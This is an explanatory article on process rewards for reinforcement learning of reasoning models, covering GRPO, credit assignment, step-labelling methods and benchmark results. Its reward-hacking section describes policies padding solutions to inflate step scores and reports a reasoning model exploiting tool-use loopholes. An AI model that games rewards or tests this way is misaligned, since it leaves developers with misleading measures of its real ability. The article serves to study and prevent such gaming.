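# Process reward design for reinforcement learning in reasoning models

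## Outcome rewards, process rewards and how a reasoning model is trained

A process reward scores the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning. The usual alternative, an outcome reward, scores only the final answer. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives scores for them and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Outcome rewards are easy to produce and, in mathematics, fairly reliable, but a single score at the end of a long solution provides little information about the solution itself. Step scores provide more information, but they are harder to produce and give models new ways to score well without reasoning well, so researchers disagree about how much they help and under what conditions.

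### The training loop

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one according to those probabilities. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing an action (the next token) in a given situation (the question plus the text so far).

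Training on reasoning starts with a question whose answer the developers already have. The software samples several complete attempts (called trajectories or rollouts in papers) from the policy. The attempts differ because every token involves a random draw, and some may reach the right answer. A scoring program gives each attempt a number, the reward, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make better attempts more probable and worse ones less probable. The process then repeats with new questions and the updated policy.

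Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models after their initial training on raw text, reduces the update to a product of two factors: the direction in which to move the parameters to make a given token more likely, and a number for how good that token was. A positive number makes the token more likely and a negative number makes it less likely. The further the number is from zero, the larger the move. Process reward design is almost entirely about how to determine that number.

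The best-known example of the loop at scale is the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model learned to reason without any human demonstrations of reasoning. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts in total, and training ran for 10,400 updates. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training did not grade the individual steps of the model's reasoning, so any case for process rewards has to account for this result.

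### Three kinds of reward

The outcome reward in that project was a simple check of correctness. For mathematics, the policy had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Guo and colleagues added a format reward, weighted equally with the outcome reward, for putting the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another.

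Other projects weight correctness and format differently. In a typical small example, *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trains a model on multiple-choice questions drawn from expert discussions. The model gets 2 points for the right option and 1 point for an explanation followed by an answer in the proper tags, so a wrong answer in the right format still earns a point. The format point is meant to stop the model from dropping its explanations, which is reasonable, but it makes part of the reward independent of correctness.

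A process reward assigns scores at points within the attempt. The standard way to produce one is with a process reward model (PRM), a second model trained to grade steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic type, which takes in the question and the solution up to some step and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how good that step looks.

Most later work takes OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) as its reference point. For this study, people labelled each line of model-written solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering lines that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and a PRM was trained to predict them. Labels on this scale are expensive, and much of the later research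 is about producing them automatically.

In that study, Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to pick the best of many finished solutions. They deliberately did not use it to train a policy with reinforcement learning, a detail that later citations often omit. Training places different demands on a grader because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction earns higher grades, whereas the solutions to pick from are fixed. Good results at picking are encouraging for training, but they don't show that the PRM would work well there too.

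### Advantages and GRPO

The raw reward is a poor signal for updating the policy. A reward of 1 is useful on a question the policy nearly always gets wrong, but it is no reason to change anything on a question the policy always gets right. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy would normally score, and use the difference, called the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm, gets the baseline from an extra model trained alongside the policy. This model is typically about as large as the policy and takes up a lot of memory.

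Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the extra model. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same question and uses the group's own average as the baseline. For attempt number i with reward r_i, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where G is the number of attempts in the group and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean.

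Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation formula for small samples, which gives about ±0.87, but the difference is unimportant. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about +1.73 and each failure's is about −0.58, so training reinforces a success more strongly when it is rare.

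Because the formula scores each attempt relative to its group, it can also reinforce wrong solutions as strongly as right ones. Under the scheme with 2 points for the answer and 1 for the layout, all four attempts might be wrong while two of them keep to the layout. The rewards are then again 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1, as they were when two attempts were right. This is tolerable for a format reward, since the layout is easy to learn and the effect fades once every attempt follows it. A process reward added in the same way would raise the same problem, but the effect would have no such natural end.

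### When every attempt fails

If all four attempts fail and there is no other reward, each attempt's numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Zero divided by zero is undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case. The policy then learns nothing from the group's rewards. The same happens when all four succeed, but that does little harm because the policy can already answer the question.

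If the policy solves a question with probability p, a group of G attempts is uniform with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question that the policy solves one time in twenty, a group of four attempts is useless about 81% of the time and a group of sixteen about 44% of the time. Larger groups help but require more compute.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured the problem in *VeriGate*, using two small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, the smaller model earned no reward on 45.6% of questions before training and 39.9% after a full pass through the data. On a harder set, DAPO-MATH, the share fell from 82.9% to 78.2% for the smaller model and from 79.2% to 77.5% for the larger one. Both models are weak by present standards, and a stronger one would solve more of these questions, but developers choose harder questions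 for stronger models, so the problem remains.

A failed group can also do some harm. GRPO includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier copy of itself, and the penalty still acts when the advantages are zero. Agrawal and colleagues point out that when this happens, the policy moves only towards the old copy, which may undo part of what it had learned.

This is the first place where step scores might help. Four failed attempts are rarely equally bad. One may go wrong in its first line and another in its last, and a step grader could score them differently even though all four final answers are wrong.

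### One wrong line

The other weakness of outcome rewards occurs even when a group contains both correct and incorrect attempts. In GRPO with outcome rewards, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. In one problem from the labelling interface that Lightman and colleagues built, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator, which is 14. Suppose one attempt at this problem has an advantage of −1 and runs as follows.

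| Line | Text of the attempt | Advantage from the outcome | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x. | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | So 5x = 2(3x − 7). | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | So 5x = 6x − 7. | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | So x = 7. | −1 | debatable |

The only mistake is in line 5, which should read 5x = 6x − 14, but the update makes the four correct lines less likely to the same degree as the incorrect one. Working out which parts of an attempt are responsible for its result is called the credit assignment problem. The term is much older than language models. *Stop Summation* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky on "how to distribute the credit of success among the multitude of decisions involved". *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares step-level scoring to a teacher pointing at the line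 where the reasoning went wrong. The 0 in the last column of the table marks that line.

Line 6 is harder to label because it follows correctly from line 5 but is false. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by using labels only up to the first mistake. That is sensible for a grader of whole solutions, but it leaves open what reward a policy in training should receive for the later steps.

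Outcome rewards can still contain step-level information. Suppose that all four attempts in the group begin with the same four lines, then two expand the bracket correctly and two do not. The shared lines receive +1 twice and −1 twice, which roughly cancels. The correct fifth line receives only +1 and the incorrect one only −1, so the mistake is penalized even though no one scored the individual steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows more generally that when attempts share an opening, GRPO behaves as if it scored that opening by the average result of the attempts that begin with it.

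But the openings must match token for token. An attempt that starts with "Call the numerator x" shares no opening with one that starts with "Let n be the top number", and once an attempt diverges from the others, its tokens are credited only according to its own final result. This problem is worse for longer attempts. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, an attempt at a grade-school problem runs to about 500 tokens, while hard competition problems take 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Zhang calls the single shared advantage a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter attempts. The success of DeepSeek-R1-Zero suggests that, given enough attempts, it works for fairly long ones too. It is still unclear how much faster or further a policy would improve if credit were assigned more accurately.

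### Reward hacking

Any reward is a stand-in for what the developers want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, from the proxy reward used in training. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Under strong pressure to raise the proxy, the policy can drift towards unusual outputs that score high on the proxy but not on the true objective. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

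Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better, though definitions vary in strictness. One formal definition, which Wang and colleagues cite, requires that performance on the true objective falls. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) requires only that the improvement comes from gaps or quirks in the measurement. The looser definition is more useful for process rewards, where a typical hack raises the step scores but leaves accuracy flat. For example, if a PRM gives a high score to any true line and the scores are added up over the attempt, a policy could restate the equation in line 3 forty times and outscore a clean six-line solution. The policy doesn't need to intend to cheat, because the update reinforces whatever scored well.

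Outcome rewards can be hacked too. A checker that compares final answers gives the same reward to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with invented working. *EvalSafetyGap* also reports that, on a test of reward hacking in tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, its descendant trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers only one pair of models on one test, so it is suggestive at best.

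Still, developers have treated learned graders as the larger risk. Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models, both outcome and process, for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. For the later DeepSeek-R1, they used a learned model of human preferences for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because they found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

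### What a designer has to decide

Using the last column of the table as a training signal requires a judge for the steps, which may be a person, a trained PRM or a program that applies fixed rules. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for programmed checks because a PRM can be gamed at the level of steps, which brings back a problem that checkable answers had removed at the level of outcomes. Programmed checks are harder to game, but they are possible only where somebody can write down what a correct step looks like.

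Process reward design also involves deciding when to turn the judgement of a step into reward. Rewarding every good step encourages the padding described above, and it also rewards work that looks good but doesn't lead to a correct answer. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to alternate between thinking and giving intermediate answers, rewards those answers only under certain conditions. Agrawal and colleagues do almost the opposite, using step scores only when every attempt in the group has failed. These conditions reflect different views of where step scores can be trusted.

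The last decision is what standard to judge each step against. Line 5 of the fraction problem is wrong by the rules of algebra, but few subjects have such clear rules. When a model reasons about a medical scan, for example, the designer may only be able to compare its steps with a reference annotation, meaning the answer, report or chain of reasoning that an expert recorded. Experts write down only part of what they know, so a correct step that is missing from the annotation can score the same as a mistake.

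## What counts as a step and how its correctness is judged

A language model produces a stream of tokens that isn't divided into steps. The stream has to be divided before any step can be scored, so every process reward relies on some convention for where one step ends and the next begins.

### Marking the steps

The most common convention is to separate steps with line breaks. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line, only so that software could separate the steps easily. Later work on mathematics mostly splits solutions at blank lines.

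Models use blank lines very differently. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve models and found that some broke their text into fragments too short to make a complete point, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. The researchers removed all the breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones.

Treating each line as a step works for a fixed set of solutions. In training, however, the policy generates its own line breaks, and the number of steps can affect the score. For instance, Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, but the same reasoning split into ten steps at 0.95 gives 0.60.

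*P2S*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, cuts the policy's reasoning into pieces of equal size so that the policy doesn't control where steps begin and end, but a cut can fall in the middle of a calculation. The PRM survey by Zheng and colleagues also lists a method that sets the boundaries according to the model's confidence.

Tags mark steps more explicitly. The usual tagged format has one block of thinking followed by one answer. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* uses a format in which the model alternates between tagged thinking and tagged intermediate answers. Asked for the capital of the country where Mount Kilimanjaro stands, the model might think, answer "Tanzania", think again and answer "Dodoma". A program can compare "Tanzania" with a recorded answer to that part of the question, so nobody has to grade free-form reasoning. But this does not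 judge the thinking between the answers, and it suits only questions that break into parts with known answers.

Agents, meaning models that act through tools, have clear step boundaries because each search, click or command is a separate event. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model that answers questions by looking things up, and treats each search, piece of reasoning or answer as a step. A model labels the steps, and how well its labels agree with a frontier model's judgements depends on the type of step. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.82 on answers, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on reasoning. The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up a tenth of the sample, but steps with clear boundaries can evidently still be hard to judge.

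### What "correct" can mean

In the fraction problem above, a judge that checks only whether each line follows from earlier ones would pass line 6 (x = 7), because it follows from the mistaken line 5 (5x = 6x − 7), but a judge that checks whether each line is true would fail it. Another judge might check only whether a step makes the attempt more likely to reach the right answer, 14. Restating line 2 ("The denominator is 3x − 7") wouldn't meet that standard, although it is true and follows from earlier lines.

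Researchers combine these standards in different ways. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from the preceding text, so line 6 counts as an error. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, combined truth with prospects by asking people to look for a "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution.

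Lightman and colleagues' written instructions require a positive step to be correct, reasonable, easy to verify and a move towards the solution. A neutral step meets every condition except the last, and anything else is negative. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs beyond mathematics, has similar criteria and marks a step as bad if checking it would take a lot of work. A correct but unexplained leap therefore fails under both schemes. However, *VersaPRM* accepts a sensible approach that later turns out to be a dead end.

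*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) distinguishes a process reward model (PRM), which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the attempt will succeed. Their scores can differ sharply. A correct first step on a very hard problem is unlikely to lead to success, while an attempt may still have a high chance of success after an error that the solver is likely to notice.

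Judging steps becomes harder after the first error. Suppose the attempt continues with line 7: "Check: 7/14 is 1/2, not 2/5, so line 5 should read 5x = 6x − 14." This line is true and corrects the earlier mistake. The labelling schemes treat it as follows:

| Line | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | *VersaPRM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, the mistake | incorrect | negative | bad |
| 6, follows from the mistake | incorrect | no label | debatable |
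| 7, the repair | incorrect | no label | can be good |

Uesato and colleagues label each step by whether the steps *so far* are correct, so every step after a mistake is labeled incorrect. Jia and colleagues define correctness in the same cumulative way, and their main treatment assumes that the model never corrects itself. Zhang and colleagues delete the steps after an error from their training data. These choices are reasonable for a grader that only has to find the first mistake, but they are poorly suited to training a policy that should catch its own mistakes, because the repair in line 7 is either labeled incorrect or given no label.

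### Human labels

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, if any. Software then labelled every earlier step correct and every later one incorrect. After cleaning, the dataset held 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed a short qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of those.

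On the training problems, the remaining annotators agreed closely about where the first mistake was, with a kappa of 0.915. When they judged whether solutions with a right final answer were fully sound, kappa fell to 0.34. Part of that fall occurs because kappa discounts chance agreement, which is high when raters call nearly everything sound. Raw agreement was still 87%. But Uesato and colleagues also observe that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake, whereas a flaw behind a right answer can be subtle. People are therefore least reliable on solutions with right answers, where an outcome reward can't detect flawed reasoning either.

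The study compared a policy trained only on final answers with one trained to imitate human-written solutions. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% of the first policy's contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One solution to a problem about face masks reached the correct total by asserting that "there are 2 days in a day". The faulty-step rates are uncertain because they depend on how many raters must find a fault. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both raters must find one and 31.7% if one rater is enough.

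Lightman and colleagues collected about eighty times as many labels, on harder problems, and released them as PRM800K. Their labellers saw the final answer but no reference solution, to avoid favouring one route. In an early phase, labellers chose among alternative next steps and continued from a neutral one if nothing better was available. Many solutions then got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress, which illustrates why correctness alone is a weak way to judge a step.

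For the rest of the project, labellers read whole solutions and stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, and retrained the PRM between rounds. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

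The resulting PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On a separate set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Apart from its cost, the dataset's main weakness is that one model wrote all the solutions, so a PRM trained on them is exposed only to that model's style and mistakes.

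### Sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, do without human labellers by defining a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. They cut a solution off after the step in question, have a model called the completer finish it N times, and compare each final answer with the known one. Suppose that N is 8 and that 6 of the continuations succeed. The soft estimate is the success rate,

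$$\frac{6}{8} = 0.75$$

and the hard estimate is 1, because a single success is enough. The method needs questions with known answers and a lot of computing, but no people. It gave Wang, Li and colleagues about 440,000 labelled solutions.

Some of the error is sampling noise. A step with a true success rate of 0.75 will score 0.5 or less about 11% of the time when N is 8. Hard estimates also become more lenient as N increases. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the step has a 1 − 0.9^N chance of getting a hard label of 1, which is 34% for N = 4 and 57% for N = 8. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard estimates matched 86% of the hand labels at N = 4 and became less accurate as N increased.

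Taking more samples doesn't remove the score's dependence on the completer. If a problem is too hard for the completer, even a perfect first step scores 0 out of 8. A wrong step can also score too high, if the completer repairs the mistake or makes a second one that happens to lead to the right answer. From line 5 of the fraction problem, a completer that carries on without checking will get x = 7 every time, and the line correctly scores 0. A completer that checks its result and backtracks might reach 14 six times out of eight, and the same false line scores 0.75. Wang, Li and colleagues found in 2023 that larger completers gave better labels, but newer completers that habitually correct themselves may well give worse labels for wrong steps.

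The estimate also describes the whole solution up to that point rather than the step alone. If an attempt has a 75% chance of success before a useless remark, it will have about the same chance afterwards, so the remark scores about 0.75. To avoid this, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to write software tests, labels most steps by how much progress they make over what came before. When people checked 450 of its labels, they changed 46 (about 10%).

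The other drawback is the amount of computation. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 continuations. At that rate, the 512 attempts per update used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero would need about 41,000. Researchers therefore tend to sample the continuations once, in advance, and train a PRM to predict the labels, so that scoring during reinforcement learning takes one pass over each attempt.

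Wang, Li and colleagues trained policies with the resulting PRM. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with a learned outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH. The comparison doesn't include a reward that only checks the final answer, which is the usual baseline today.

### Model judges and programmed checks

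A language model can also judge each step directly from the question and the solution, without a known answer. The judge behind *PRO-Step*'s labels agreed with the researchers' own labels on 84% of steps in a sample of 50 attempts. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses extra computing to verify each solution more than once, and uses neither human labels nor known answers. Repeated checks help with random errors, but not with a mistake that the judge makes every time.

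A program can check a step without making random slips. It could test line 5 by setting x to 1, which makes 2(3x − 7) equal to −8 and 6x − 7 equal to −1. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) obtains step labels from software that checks logical and mathematical arguments. The survey by Zheng and colleagues names Z3 and Isabelle as examples. However, the step has to be in a form the software can read, which is far from how models normally write.

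*Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) applies rule-based step checking outside mathematics, to the assessment of medical trials. Researchers who combine trial results first assess each trial's risk of bias, meaning whether its design or conduct could have distorted the result. Published guidelines set the criteria and the decision path from individual judgements to a final rating, so a program can check whether a model's steps follow the path. These checkers, called Verifiable Process Reward Models, supply rewards for reinforcement learning. The trained models scored 6.5% higher on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, than models trained with outcome checks alone.

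This is some of the better evidence for step rewards, since programmed checks are hard to game, but it comes from an unusually orderly task. A rule can check that a rating follows from the answers before it, but other evidence is needed to check that those answers describe the trial correctly. Much of medicine has no such decision path, so designers there have to rely on reference annotations.

### Training a PRM without step labels

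Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only to predict whether the final answer would be right, yet its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. They explain that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, so the model learned to do that instead. They warn that this may be specific to simple mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

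Jia and colleagues try to produce the effect deliberately. Their PRM gives each step t a probability p_t that the attempt contains an error by that point. Training combines these into one prediction for the whole attempt and compares it with whether the final answer was wrong. Since one bad step spoils a solution, the natural way to combine them is to take the highest p_t. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the PRM soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step and became an outcome model in all but name. They use a weighted average instead:

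$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Steps with a higher error probability get more weight, but every step gets some, and the constant α sets how uneven the weights are. For three steps with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37, while the weighted average is 0.52 with α = 1 and 0.90 with α = 0.1. The method cannot detect when a right answer rests on bad steps, and it treats every such attempt as free of errors.

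Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without final answers too. They insert a plus sign after each step that might be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then read off how probable an ordinary language model finds those signs. The score for an error at step j is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a plus after each of the first four lines of the fraction problem and 0.7 to a minus after line 5. Multiplying these gives a score of 0.46 for an error at line 5. Any labeling that marks line 5 as correct scores at most 0.20, because the probability of a plus there is only 0.3, so line 5 is the best candidate for the error. Gadetsky and colleagues score many solutions together, because models judge better when the input includes other examples, and train a PRM to find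 error positions that get high scores.

At first, the joint score could be misleadingly high when every solution had the same error position, so a correction was added. A more fundamental limit is that the language model itself produces the labels, so an error that it misclassifies as correct will pass.

Zhong and colleagues use another method, which requires the final answer but no step labels. Given the answer, the policy writes several chains of reasoning towards it, and the method keeps the one that makes the answer most probable. A step in a new attempt scores well if the text up to that point makes some remaining part of the chosen reasoning more probable. A valid solution that differs greatly from the chosen reasoning could therefore score poorly.

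### How well PRMs find the first error

ProcessBench, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues built from their reformatted solutions, provides a way to compare these methods. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first error in each solution. The researchers consulted up to five annotators per solution and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. This removed many of the cases where correctness is most debatable, so PRMs probably score higher on ProcessBench than they would on unfiltered solutions.

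The annotations also show errors that an outcome reward can miss. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The models that wrote these solutions date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

The test measures how often a PRM finds the exact first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts an error-free one. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two rates, so it is low unless both are high. On Omni-MATH, one PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 95.0% of the error-free solutions but found the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7.

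Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained PRMs that differed in the source of their labels and measured how often each one picked a right answer from eight attempts.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen's own | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
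| Continuations, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

The PRM trained on human labels located errors best, despite having the least data. Its training solutions also differed from the others, so the cleanest comparison is between labels from the model judge and labels from Qwen's own continuations, which covered the same 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained on the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher. Keeping only the solutions where the judge and the continuations agreed on the error's location left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on that portion did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

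Success at picking solutions is weak evidence that a PRM can judge steps. The PRMs score about the same in the last column, and none of them beat taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that picking a flawed solution with a right answer counts as a success here, so a PRM is not penalized for accepting bad steps. They also found that many existing PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which suggests that they had drifted towards judging the answer.

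The methods without step labels have narrowed the gap in locating errors. Jia and colleagues' PRM averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 27.8 for a PRM trained on continuation labels with the same base model and solutions. The gain was largest on MATH, the subset on which they had tuned α, and an older method did better on the two hardest subsets. Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised PRM averaged 48.4, while the same language model used directly as a judge averaged 37.2. This PRM has 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the others, so its score isn't directly comparable with theirs.

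Human step labels, or something close to them, still seem to matter for this task. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a 9.2% improvement over a PRM trained on step labels in the same set-up. But the strongest PRM in its comparison was the Qwen team's January 2025 model, which was trained on far more step-level data.

All these PRMs are small, and a current frontier model asked to check each step would probably find many more errors. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that general models prompted to criticise solutions already did better than the open PRMs of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained for reasoning, did best. Using such a judge in training means running it on every attempt, which takes much more compute than running a small PRM.

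## From step scores to a training update

A PRM or a checking program produces one score per step, but a policy update needs an advantage for every token. The rule for converting scores into advantages can determine whether the same PRM improves a policy or ruins it.

### One reward per attempt or credit for each step

The simplest rule averages the step scores and adds the result to the attempt's reward. Suppose a PRM gives the six lines of the fraction attempt 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.67. Another six-line attempt goes wrong in its second line and scores 0 from there on, so it averages 0.17. Both final answers are wrong, so an outcome reward can't separate the two attempts, but the averages can. This attempt-level credit requires no change to GRPO, and random errors in the step scores partly cancel out. But every token in an attempt still receives the same advantage, including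 the tokens in incorrect steps.

Step-level credit gives each step's tokens their own advantage, so a single update can make line 4 more likely and line 5 less likely. An error in a step's score also directly affects the update to that step's tokens.

A reward defined step by step may still produce attempt-level credit. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) defines a bonus as the change in a reasoning-quality score from each point in the text to the next. Under GRPO, these changes add up to the score of the finished response, so the software doesn't need to score the intermediate points, and all tokens share one bonus.

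Outcome rewards give some step-level credit when attempts share an opening, and *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* found that shared openings are common in real training. A step-level method therefore has to improve on the credit GRPO already provides.

### Adding up the later steps

Shao and colleagues included a step-level version of GRPO in the 2024 paper that introduced the algorithm. A PRM scores every step of every attempt in the group. The software pools all these scores into one set R and normalises each with the pooled mean and standard deviation. For step j of attempt i,

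$$\tilde r_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The advantage of a token is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps:

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{j \,\ge\, \text{step}(t)} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

Each step is credited with the scores of later steps, which it can affect, but not with those of earlier steps, which it can't change. In an example group of two attempts with three steps each, the pooled step scores have a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.24.

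| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A, scores | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attempt A, advantages | +0.42 | −0.71 | +1.13 |
| Attempt B, scores | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attempt B, advantages | −0.42 | −0.28 | −0.14 |

The update makes A's bad second step less likely, as intended. It also strongly reinforces A's third step, which builds on the bad one, and discourages every step of B.

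Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model this way, and it did slightly better on two benchmarks than the same model trained with one score per attempt. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reported in *Rewarding Progress* that automatically labelled PRMs had until then improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2%. They thought such a small gain raised serious doubts about whether these PRMs were useful at all.

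### Why a sum can mislead

In the example, A's scores add up to 2.0 and B's to 1.8, so the sum ranks A higher even though A contains a bad step. One bad step is usually enough to spoil a proof or a calculation, however good the other steps are. The minimum ranks B higher, at 0.6 to A's 0.2, and so does the product that Lightman and colleagues used, at 0.22 to 0.16.

The sum also depends on the number of steps. If A gains ten harmless remarks that score 0.9 each, its sum rises to 11.0 while its minimum stays at 0.2. Normalising the scores doesn't solve this, because any step that scores above the pooled mean increases the advantage of every token before it, which encourages padding. Steps that score below the mean reduce those advantages, so on problems that are hard for it, a policy can raise its advantages by writing fewer steps.

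The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this a structural bias in standard reinforcement learning, which adds up future rewards by default. *Stop Summation* shows the effect in a real attempt at a problem about rotating a complex number. The attempt began with three steps of planning, which the PRM scored highly, followed by six steps of working that contained errors. Summing the rewards made the planning more likely and the faulty working less likely. That looks reasonable for one update, but over many updates it teaches the policy to plan without ever calculating.

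### Scoring by the worst step

PURE, the method in *Stop Summation*, replaces the sum with a minimum. If w is the step with the lowest score in an attempt of n steps, the return for step t, meaning the total reward credited to it before the software subtracts a baseline, is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

All steps up to the worst one receive that step's score because they led to it. Later steps receive nothing, since they can't raise the minimum score.

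In practice, PURE rescales the scores and leaves the rest of the training code alone. Each score is multiplied by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Jia and colleagues use this same kind of weighting to train a PRM without step labels. With the constant T at 0.1, as in the experiments, A's bad step gets 99.8% of the weight. A's rescaled scores add up to 0.20 and B's to 0.60, so the ordinary summing code now gives a value very close to the minimum.

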